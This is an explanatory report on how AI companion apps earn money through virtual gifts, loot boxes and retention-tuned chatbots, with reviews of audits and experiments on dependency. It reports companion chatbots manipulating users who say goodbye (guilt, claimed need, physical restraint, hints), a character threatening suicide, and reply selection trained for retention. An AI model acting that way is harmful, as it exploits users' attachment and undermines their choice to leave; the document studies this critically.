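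Suppose a present costs 600 coins and the puzzle game now yields 150 coins a day (both numbers are invented). Before August, the user could earn the present in about a day, but now they have to play for four days or pay $8.99. If they pay, the present takes the relationship to a new level and makes the next chapter of the character's story available. That chapter requires hearts, and the smallest pack is 50 hearts for $19.90. A user who had never paid before could spend almost $29 in one evening. A pack of 200 hearts is $39.90, four times as many for about twice the price, which encourages people to buy far more than they need for the chapter they want to read.

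The wait makes the top-up attractive. One reviewer on Enjoy's App Store page liked the app and named the slow pace of earning silver coins as its only drawback. Someone close to the next level with a favourite character has a reason to pay, while a person with no particular character in mind can stop playing.

Enjoy's revenue has risen sharply, according to estimates by the data firm Diandian that 虎嗅 cites. The app earned about $91,000 in November 2025, $533,000 in August 2026 and $725,000 in October. In the 30 days to 28 November it earned $3.01 million, 86% of it in the United States. That total is more than Character.AI earned from subscriptions in August.

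The timing makes it doubtful that the scarcer coins caused the jump in revenue. Revenue rose by only 1.5% in September, the first full month after the change, and the big jump came more than two months later. New users explain part of it, since downloads rose by 74% compared with the previous 30 days. But revenue rose by 375%, so revenue per new download went from about $1.65 to $4.50. Existing users may have started spending more, or the new ones may have spent heavily at once. One exceptional month isn't enough to tell which happened, or whether the spending will last.

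### Linky: random draws and slot machines

Linky belongs to the Beijing company Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维). The company's "AI social" business, which consists of Linky, had revenue of more than $1 million in its best month of 2024, according to 昆仑万维's *2024 年年度报告* (2025). Twelve such months would have brought in less than 2% of the company's revenue. In the following year's report, *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026), the company gives no figure for Linky, but tells investors that better characters and models led users to interact with characters for longer and made users more willing to pay. It also claims that Linky earns far more per user than similar products. These claims are promotional, and the company doesn't say whether the longer interactions caused the spending, but it evidently regards both as achievements.

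The Australian App Store listing for Skywork AI's *Linky AI* offers coin packs from 180 coins for A$1.99 to 14,200 coins for A$149.99. It also offers two subscriptions, Pro at A$14.99 and Gold at A$29.99. The largest coin pack costs about as much as ten Pro payments, and nothing in the list suggests that a user can buy it only once. The listing carries Apple's label for apps that contain loot boxes.

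The loot boxes are cards of varying rarity that users draw at random with in-app currency. Rauh and colleagues describe this as an explicit gambling mechanism. They also found slot-machine games in the app's game centre.

A random draw makes it hard to know what a card will cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each draw costs 50 coins and has a 2% chance of producing the card the user wants. On average the user needs 50 draws, or 2,500 coins, which cost about A$32 at the rate of the 2,360-coin pack. But 36% of users (0.98⁵⁰) would still not have the card after 50 draws, and 13% would not have it after 100 draws, at about A$64. A user who got it on the first draw would pay about 64 cents. If the card shows a character the user is attached to, a different card is no substitute, so the most attached users have the strongest reason to keep drawing.

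### Free coins, daily rewards and levels

Companies use virtual currency to reward behaviour they want. Linky and Paradot, like Replika, reward users for opening the app each day. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Paradot also reward users for turning on notifications and, like HiWaifu, for trying particular features, some of which turn out to require payment. Linky puts its daily reward of free coins on the subscription screen, so users who collect it are likely to see the paid plans every day.

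These rewards cost the company almost nothing, because it creates the coins itself. They let people who can't pay use some of the extras, and they show everyone what coins are good for before they spend money on them. They also favor frequent visits over long ones.

Levels reward users for staying longer. Linky, Paradot and Replika each track the user's "relationship" with a character and unlock features as it advances, including greater "intimacy". Replika awards coins for each new level, increases the amount every ten levels, and gives subscribers gems as well. A user at level 40 who moves to another app starts again at level 1. That may matter little to someone who values only the conversation, but for other users the level shows what they would lose by leaving.

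Companies can also use the character to sell. In Replika, the companion stands in the background of the subscription screen and reacts happily when the user buys something for it. This reaction may matter more to users than a shop assistant's would, because they use the app for the companion's company.

### The Trinity College Dublin audit

Rauh and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, have made the most systematic comparison of these designs. They began with a published list of companion apps, kept those available on Google Play, and added apps they found by searching the Irish and British stores for "ai companion". They then narrowed the list to apps that focused on simulating relationships and let users customise a character in detail, and selected the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Nomi, the plainest of the five, centres on one-to-one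 relationships and has no games, levels or shop.

One researcher recorded a scripted walk-through of each app in three rounds. In the first, the researcher opened an account and created a character. The second covered everything a user could do before paying, including chatting, changing the settings and visiting any shops or games. In the third, the researcher bought a small amount of in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25 hours, to see what notifications it sent and how the character responded afterwards.

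The whole team annotated the first round to develop a shared sense of what to look for. Two researchers then annotated the later rounds of each app independently and met to match up their findings. The team used pairs to catch more of the patterns in a complicated interface, and did not require the two annotators to agree.

The team sorted most dark patterns into two groups. Information-flow patterns hide, delay or misstate something the user needs to know, as when an app claims that a character has "infinite" memory. Choice patterns restrict the user's options or present them unevenly, for example with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" to decline. The team put the remaining patterns in a separate category.

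| App | Information flow | Choice | Sum of these two | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 50 | 13 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 37 | 13 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 35 | 18 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 34 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 31 | 20 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 187 | 89 |

Replika, the app best known for its subscription, has the most patterns in both main groups. Many of the patterns across the five apps involved selling subscriptions. The team recorded 15 on subscription pages and 20 in advertisements for subscriptions inside the apps.

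But the audit can't show which way of charging leads to the worst design, because all five apps sell both a subscription and an in-app currency. Replika also has a long sign-up survey, a diary and a room to furnish, so it has more screens where faults could be found. And the counts don't measure severity, since a button that is hard to see and a feature that could cost someone hundreds of dollars each count as one pattern.

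When the category of other patterns is added to the counts, Replika still comes first with 63, but Linky moves from fourth place to second with 59, and Nomi falls from second to last with 50. This category includes many game-like features, such as rewards for inviting friends and functions that unlock at a certain level. It is also the least settled category, with annotators disagreeing about 12% of its entries, twice the audit's average. The disputed cases included a character that thanked the user for a purchase. Annotators also disagreed over whether offering random draws without a warning was a dark pattern.

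The walk-throughs were too short to reach the higher levels, where a long-standing user might face stronger pressure to spend or find little left to buy. The researcher signed up as a man looking for female characters, and other users may see different things. Walk-throughs show how an interface works, but not how many people give in to the pressure to spend or regret what they spent.

To see whether ordinary users noticed the same problems, the team searched 13,984 Google Play reviews for the ones closest in wording to each type of behaviour. In the search for bugs or poor performance, an average of about 14 of the 20 closest matches for each app did describe them, compared with about 6 of 20 for each of the two main groups of dark patterns. Users may care more about crashes than about manipulation, but the researchers point out that people often fail to notice dark patterns, and that reviewers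 don't use terms like "choice architecture", which makes such complaints harder to find.

### Why a few attached users can matter most

An app's income from virtual goods is

purchase revenue = number of users × share who buy × purchases per buyer × average price

Hours of use don't appear in this formula, and in the earlier example, longer use by people who bought nothing only added to the company's costs. Suppose instead that five users become so attached to a character that each buys a $39.99 pack of coins every week. Together they bring in about $870 a month before store fees. If each also talks for another 100 hours, the extra computing costs $10 in total, at two cents an hour.

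Time limits how many advertisements a person can watch or messages they can send, but it doesn't limit spending on virtual gifts in the same way. A user can buy several in a minute, and a company can always add a more expensive one. Spending is limited by the buyer's money and how much the gesture matters to them. A company that relies on gift sales therefore has a reason to make a few relationships very intense, even if most people use the app casually.

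Two App Store reviews of Linky AI show how loosely use and spending can be connected. One reviewer enjoyed the app and wrote at length about its stories, but called the prices of character art "outrageous" and told others not to buy it. The other reported being addicted and staying up all night with the app, but had not bought the paid plan. Neither seems to have brought in much revenue at that point, apart from the advertisements the second reviewer complained about. That reviewer expected to try the plan eventually, though, so compulsive use may still have led to a sale.

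Attachment depends partly on hours of use, because most people need to spend time with a character before they care enough to buy it presents. A company can't know in advance who will become a high spender, so it also benefits from attracting many users and keeping them for a while.

None of the three companies publishes how spending is distributed among its users, so it is uncertain how much they depend on a small group. Cat Box's one-yuan top-ups could come from many occasional buyers or from fewer people who pay every day. If half of its purchase revenue came from those top-ups, and 5% of 1.5 million monthly users bought them, each buyer would have topped up about 32 times a month.

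### Gifts as ordinary entertainment

There is a good case that most of this spending is harmless. 虎嗅 points out that people have paid for television dramas, novels and games for years, and that AI characters add another way to enjoy the same things. Chinese readers were buying online novels by the chapter long before Cat Box existed. Players of otome games, romance games made mainly for women, pay for outfits and new scenes with characters they know to be fictional. Someone who spends 30 yuan a month on a story they look forward to is buying something they want at a modest price, and it would be condescending to treat the purchase as a sign of dependency.

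Cosmetic items fit this defence best. A user who buys a companion a coat can see the coat and its price, and gets the whole benefit at once. The money also pays for the computing used by people who never buy anything. Even high total spending does not necessarily indicate dependency, since many hobbies cost more than 1,000 yuan in three months.

The defence is weaker when the user doesn't want the item for its own sake. On Enjoy, a present also buys progress towards a closer relationship, so someone may pay for a salad they don't want because the relationship won't progress without it. One test is whether the user would still buy the item if it had no effect on the character's level or behaviour. A collector of outfits would, but many buyers of virtual salad probably would not.

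Random draws also prevent people from judging whether a card is worth the money, because they don't know what it will cost. In-app currency has a milder version of this effect, which Cat Box largely avoids by selling 100 units for exactly one yuan, so prices are easy to convert. Its users are more likely to lose track of their total spending than of any single price.

Alongside its defence, 虎嗅 warns that a company that keeps using the plot to prompt purchases from people who depend on a character may earn more for a while but lose their trust. The risk of losing trust would restrain a company that expects its users to stay for years and to have alternatives, but it would do less to restrain one whose best customers feel unable to leave. Chinese rules in force since July 2026 accordingly forbid providers from making such dependence a goal of their service.

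## Experiments on how chatbots hold users, and what that does to them

A companion app's prices, gifts and levels are easy to see, but the company can also influence what its characters write. Chai and Meta have published accounts of how they test chatbots and choose between them, which show how a commercial goal such as retention can end up favouring some replies over others. Independent researchers have measured how clingy or affectionate chatbots affect their users.

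### Training replies for retention

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of Chai's method. The researchers started with a fairly small language model and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then used 50 million partial conversations from the app to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept writing afterwards, and another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to every message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

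With this method, nobody at the company has to decide what makes a reply engaging. If people tend to keep writing when a character asks a question or seems upset, the reward model can learn to score such replies higher.

Chai tested the method by randomly assigning new users to different versions of the chatbot and following them for 30 days. Choosing replies likely to keep the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention on day 30 by 12.1%, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. Choosing replies users were unlikely to reject made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. A reward model that combined both criteria made conversations 16.8% longer and raised retention by 30.3%. These are relative gains, so if 10% of users would otherwise have remained on day 30, the combined version would have kept about 13%.

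The longest conversations therefore didn't bring the best retention. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, a 2024 paper about Microsoft's former chatbot Zo, similarly reports that users with the longest sessions came back for fewer sessions. That is only a correlation, and people who like long sessions may differ from others in many ways, but Chai's result comes from a randomised test.

A subscription company could get most of the extra retention by avoiding replies that users reject, with hardly any increase in conversation length. A company that charges by the message would have more reason to choose the combined version, which brought more people back and kept them talking longer. Neither result shows that users became dependent. People reject replies they find poor, so much of the gain may have come from a better product. Chai measured conversation length, reply ratings and whether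 users returned, but not whether they wished they had stopped sooner.

Chai stopped at four candidate replies because of computing costs. Writing four costs about four times as much as writing one. Going from four to sixteen made conversations another 14% longer but would have quadrupled the cost again. Each added second of waiting for a reply also shortened conversations by about 3%. As computing gets cheaper and faster, companies can afford to generate more candidates to find the reply that keeps someone talking.

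Chai has kept the same goals since. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) measures a chatbot's quality by retention and engagement. On the *Applied Research* page of its website, the company credits better AI with increases in "monetization and engagement". In a June 2025 announcement carried by the Ohio television station WFMJ, it said that newer training methods had improved retention on day 30, but didn't say by how much.

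Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, uses similar measures for its social chatbots. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's developers judge each new version mainly by how regularly people use it and how much they use it when they do.

Training on users' approval can have a different effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions. The version they trained hardest got more of them but began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react with "Love" to a warm goodbye. The signal a company chooses can therefore lead a chatbot to keep users talking or to end conversations early.

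### How six apps reply to a goodbye

Rauh and colleagues looked for dark patterns across whole apps, whereas *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) focuses on the moment when a user says goodbye. This is a useful test because the user has just said that they want to stop.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. More than half of the longest conversations included one, so a chatbot that resists goodbyes would do so most often with people who have talked for a long time.

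The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two coders independently judged whether each reply was manipulative and almost always agreed.

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed advertisements at the time |
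|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Across the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. About a third of these suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that the character would suffer if left alone, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Others hinted that the user would miss something, or described the character physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

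These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users of such apps write many of the characters. A jealous vampire who grabs the user's arm may be the kind of drama some people came for. Replika's replies are harder to explain this way because the company supplies the companion.

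The apps with advertisements gave manipulative replies 43% of the time on average, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI together. But Chai, which also showed advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five, so the difference is weak evidence against advertising. Chai has also written the most openly about training for retention. If users tended to reject clingy goodbyes, that training may have taught its chatbots to avoid them.

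### The effect on staying and on wanting to quit

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers had built for the experiment. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a later experiment, 1,137 different people read a short farewell exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments.

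| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
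| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The researchers assigned the replies at random, which shows that the replies caused the difference. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed longer. Those who received the hint stayed out of curiosity. Anger led people to send more messages but not to spend more time, apparently because they were telling the chatbot off. Three-quarters of those who answered a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other participants called the chatbot clingy or possessive.

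The hint kept people longest and didn't make readers more likely to want to quit. Physical restraint and claiming to need the user raised the intention to quit by more than 20 points. A company that tested replies for both effects would keep the hint and drop the other two. It might also escape criticism, since readers were no more inclined to warn others about the app after seeing the hint than after the neutral reply.

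A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint after conversations of five and fifteen minutes. It worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a bond with the chatbot. The pressure is also fairly mild, since most people would answer a friend who said there was one more thing, and the extra time was less than a minute and a half.

That minute and a half is worth very different amounts depending on how the company charges. At the invented rates used earlier, 82 more seconds would bring in about 0.07 cents from advertising, and computing would cost 0.05 cents. Under a flat subscription, the company would pay the same 0.05 cents and get no extra revenue. But at the eight euro cents that a message can cost on Tipsy Chat, the 3.4 additional messages would bring in about 27 euro cents. People would probably send fewer messages if they had to pay for them,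 though curiosity about what the character was going to say might lead them to buy another one or two.

A subscription company gains from such replies only if they also bring people back later, which the experiments didn't measure. It loses if they annoy people into cancelling. Replika nevertheless gave manipulative replies to almost a third of goodbyes. Either the company expected them to help retention, or nobody there had chosen them. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the replies came from training, came from the developers' instructions or had emerged on their own.

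### The app that let people go

Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. The company is a public benefit corporation, an American form of for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The app had no advertisements or premium extras when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, but they don't report who pays for it.

This fits the theory that companies manipulate users to earn revenue, because a company that earns nothing from an extra message or an upgrade has less reason to keep users from leaving. It also shows that manipulative replies aren't unavoidable when language models are used for companionship, since Flourish can accept a goodbye.

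But Flourish, unlike the other apps, offers support with wellbeing rather than romance or drama, and its developers may have given it stricter instructions. Either difference, rather than its revenue, could explain the result. A public benefit corporation can also charge for messages or show advertisements, so the legal form alone wouldn't remove the incentive.

Better evidence would come from a company that changed how it charged without changing its chatbot. Character.AI came close when it introduced advertising in mid-2025. If researchers had sampled its chatbots' replies to users' goodbyes every month before and after, a sudden rise in attempts to keep users from leaving would have suggested that advertising was the cause, although the company was also replacing its models during that period. A better test would randomly assign users of one app to pay by subscription or by message, then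 compare what the chatbot learned to say to each group.

### What sixteen young adults described

Short experiments leave out people who have been attached to a companion for months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their conversations, choosing important moments from the whole relationship.

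Participants described chatbots that followed almost every answer with another question, asked for reassurance or acted jealous. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him and would not accept that she did. When a Character.AI user tried to leave a character who had become controlling, the character threatened to kill himself. She had not known that another user had based him on a mentally ill character from a book. The company evidently failed to block the threat, but that doesn't mean anyone there planned it.

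One user's account links a character's behaviour directly to revenue. A woman using an app called BIMOBIMO had a daily allowance of free messages. When she argued with her companion, he would block her, and she had to win him back. Doing so quickly used up her allowance, "and then you have to pay for more". Under a flat subscription, the same quarrel would have earned the company nothing extra. A single user's experience can't show whether the company designed the quarrels to make money, but a chatbot trained to increase purchases could learn to start them.

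Six of the 16 participants used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps, and some of those chatbots behaved in similar ways. When one user told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, the reply included a worry that he might stop talking to it once his life improved. So a chatbot can sound needy even if its company doesn't run a companion app or charge for gifts or messages. The neediness could also come from the user's description of the character he wants, or from the romantic fiction that models learn from.

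Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The idea is useful, but a study of 16 people can't show how common such designs are. Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants because they had already posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, describes how the relationships began and ended. Most participants thought the relationship had done them good overall. They described feeling understood, gaining confidence or having somewhere to take problems they didn't want to put on friends. Seven had broken up with their companion, and five of them went back.

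Some of these cases come close to dependency or compulsive use as defined earlier. A Cat Box user couldn't stay away for more than a few days and compared the experience to taking drugs. A Kindroid user whose friends disapproved of AI lied to them about using it, tried to stop, and returned because he was lonely. A Replika user gave up gaming and calls with friends to text her companion every night, which looks like displacement, but she left after her exams. Another user deleted Character.AI after about two months, once she had recovered from a break-up and was seeing more of her friends. For several months, an app might not have been able to tell from its data which users would leave and which couldn't.

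### Attachment and the wish to give care

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) offers a psychological explanation for why people find it hard to leave AI companions. Attachment theory, first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers, holds that people seek closeness to someone who makes them feel safe, turn to that person in distress, miss them when they are gone, and explore the world more confidently because of them. De Freitas, who led the goodbye experiments, argues that companion users show all of these signs, although he considers the evidence for greater confidence the weakest.

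In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users placed the chatbot below all their human relationships. The comparison is correlational, and people who want a close relationship with a chatbot are more likely to choose Replika. But it suggests that attachment to a companion differs from ordinary use of an assistant.

De Freitas adds that companions appeal to people's wish to look after others. When a character begs the user to stay, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be suffering. If this is right, it matters most for companies that sell virtual goods, because the wish to comfort a character can lead users to buy it a present, or food when it is hungry in a game like Enjoy, rather than just talk to it.

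The goodbye experiments give this explanation only limited support. The reply claiming to need the user appeals most directly to the wish to give care, but it kept people for less time than any other manipulative reply. Guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed. These results are still consistent with De Freitas's theory, because he predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached, and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Nobody has yet tested that prediction in an experiment.

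### Longer use and dependence

If long conversations made people dependent, a company paid by the hour would profit from causing harm, even unintentionally. A large trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab bears on this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

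People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These links held after the researchers accounted for people's earlier scores, and the link with emotional dependence was the strongest. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to talk for longer, so these results are correlations. Long conversations may have made people more dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have talked longer. A difficult month could also have caused both.

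Participants in the trial used chatbots much less than people often use companion apps. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, while Character.AI's active users reportedly averaged two hours. Average scores for dependence and problematic use were also near the bottom of their scales after the first week, so the trial provides little evidence about severe cases.

The randomised part of the trial gives a reason not to treat minutes of use as a measure of dependence. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those who used text, but they were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison is weaker than a purely randomised one, because the voice changed how long people talked. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users.

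Conversation topics also had mixed effects. For the same amount of use, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. This doesn't fit the common assumption that intimate conversation creates dependence.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what makes a companion hard to leave. It draws on a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less.

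The researchers, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found a pattern in an open language model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship. By adding or subtracting that pattern, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, expressed feelings, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations.

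In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the cold ones more. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two throughout.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who talked to a relationship-seeking version felt on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those who talked to a cold version, and their sadness increased faster over the month. They were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. The comparisons between warm and cold versions come from random assignment.

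The moderately warm version, halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest one, was the most engaging and created the most attachment. The warmest version put some people off. A company that tested several personalities and kept the one people used most could arrive at that moderate level of warmth without knowing anything about attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also found that for 23% of participants, ratings of wanting rose while ratings of liking fell, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that a relationship-seeking version, compared with a cold one, produced this pattern in one additional person out of every 23. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, which is closer to how people use companion apps, the estimate was one in 11.

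This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's personality can push people towards dependency, but it falls well short of showing that one person in 11 becomes dependent. The researchers measured wanting by sadness at the end of conversations, which isn't the same as being unable to stop. Participants spent only a few minutes a day with the chatbot, on a fixed schedule, and nobody had to neglect friends or pay to continue. Some of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot.

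A company that tests a warm chatbot only in users' first conversations would see much better reactions than it would a month later. Chai's quicker tests tracked conversation length for about twelve hours, though its 30-day tests would have picked up some later disappointment. Falling enjoyment should eventually lead subscribers to cancel, which is Kuyda's core argument. But if users still want the companion after they start enjoying it less, they may renew anyway. The trial didn't involve a subscription, so it can't show how often that would happen.

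Surprisingly, memory mostly made no difference to how much participants liked the chatbot or how attached they became, though they could easily tell whether it remembered them. Replika and Tipsy Chat both charge for better memory, and critics often describe it as a way to bind users. Four weeks may be too short to test whether it does, because a chatbot's memory is worth more to a user after three years than after three weeks.

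### Loneliness as a cause and an effect

De Freitas reviews experiments, including his own, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. Over a week of use, the relief returned each day but didn't build up.

When the relief wears off, people have a good reason to return the next day, and the company gains a regular user. Daily use alone isn't dependency, but it becomes a problem if the companion replaces something that would have helped for longer. In another experiment that De Freitas describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot did. He notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

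Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after a month had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health compared with the cold versions. People who had talked about emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who had talked about politics. Both comparisons were randomised. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared this group with 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once, and found no difference, whereas the political group had improved. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help but did no harm, though the evidence is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them.

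Average loneliness fell slightly in the OpenAI and MIT trial too, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, had caused either change. A six-week study with such a group found better wellbeing among students who used a wellness companion, according to De Freitas. That product was designed to support students, so the result may not apply to apps designed to sell them romance.

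Loneliness also leads people to companion apps, which makes surveys of existing users hard to interpret. Many of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had started when they had nobody to talk to. One had no family or friends near her university, and another came back to his companions after a year because he was lonely again. Researchers who surveyed these people only while they were using an app would have found heavy use and loneliness together, even if the app had caused none of the loneliness.

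The two directions can reinforce each other. A lonely person may turn to an AI companion, feel better for an evening and have less reason to call a friend. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships. As those relationships weakened, the company would gain more loyal users, whether it charged by the month, the message or the gift.

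## Mobile games: random draws, high spenders and attempts to limit them

The chatbot experiments measured time, messages and feelings, but not spending. Mobile games offer better evidence on spending. Games sold in-app currency and random draws long before Replika launched, and researchers have studied who buys them, why, and what happened when governments intervened.

### A small paying minority

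Many mobile games are free to play and earn most of their money from a few players. In 2018, 5.5% of players supplied more than 67% of mobile game revenue, according to a figure cited in *Heavy spenders in digital games*. Companies can afford to let most people play for free because the games run mostly on the player's own phone, so another hour of play costs the company almost nothing. A player who hasn't bought anything does little harm to profits and may still buy something later.

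Players buy characters, outfits and help with difficult stages, often through random draws called loot boxes. An older name, gacha, comes from Japanese toy vending machines. *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes* (Close and Lloyd) traces gacha's first use in video games to the Japanese version of the online game MapleStory in 2004. By 2020, loot boxes were earning more than $15 billion a year worldwide, according to an estimate cited in *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024).

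### The cost of a 1% chance

Suppose a player wants one particular character, and each draw has a probability *p* of producing it. Then

average number of draws needed = 1 ÷ *p*

share of players with nothing after *n* draws = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per draw, players need an average of 100 draws to get the item, but about 37% of them (0.99¹⁰⁰) still don't have it after 100. The table shows how the cost builds up at an invented price of $2 a draw.

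| Draws | Players still without the character | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | $138 |
| 100 | 37% | $200 |
| 200 | 13% | $400 |
| 300 | 5% | $600 |
| 460 | 1% | $920 |

Someone who has failed 100 times still needs another 100 draws on average, because earlier failures don't improve the odds. They have already spent $200 without getting the character, which may make it harder to stop. If the company guaranteed the character on the hundredth draw, the average cost would fall to about $127 and nobody would pay more than $200.

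If all players wanted the character equally and kept drawing until they got it, luck alone would make 5% of them pay about 20% of the total. Actual spending is far more concentrated than that, so high spenders must differ from other players in more than luck.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

High spenders may be more likely than other players to have trouble with gambling. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* and found that those who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems. The link accounted for 5.4% of the variation between people, compared with 0.4% for spending on other items in games. A general habit of overspending would have produced similar figures for both, so the randomness seems to matter.

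People who volunteer for a survey about loot boxes may be unusual, and they may guess what the researchers hope to find. In *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019), Zendle and Cairns therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who had not signed up for a loot box study and did not know the survey's purpose. The figure was almost the same, at 5.1%. Close and Lloyd's review found similar results in about a dozen studies from several countries. They describe the link as moderate, and at least comparable to the links between problem gambling and depression or alcohol dependence.

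*Needs, Passions and Loot Boxes* (2023) gives three possible explanations for the link between buying loot boxes and gambling problems: people with gambling problems may buy more loot boxes, loot boxes may lead people into gambling, or each may reinforce the other.

Comparing the same people before and after a change can help separate these explanations. Zendle (2019), in *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, studied 112 players of Heroes of the Storm, an online battle game whose developer had removed its loot boxes. The results were complicated, but problem gamblers generally appeared to spend less in the game after the change. This suggests that loot boxes had been drawing extra money from people with gambling problems. The study doesn't show whether loot boxes cause such problems, and its sample is small for studying a minority of players.

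Evidence that loot box buyers are worse off in ways other than problem gambling is weaker. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* compared buyers with people who had played games with loot boxes in the past month but had not bought any. The buyers' average score for problem gambling was about twice as high (2.20 against 1.07), but their scores for wellbeing and distress were nearly the same. Most buyers spend little, though, so serious harm to a few of them might not show up in the averages.

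### Who supplies the revenue

*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) pooled surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5% of spenders, who each spent more than about $100 a month, provided half the revenue. Close and Lloyd, using the same data, report that almost a third of this top group were problem gamblers. If those people spent as much on average as the rest of the group, they provided about a sixth of all loot box revenue.

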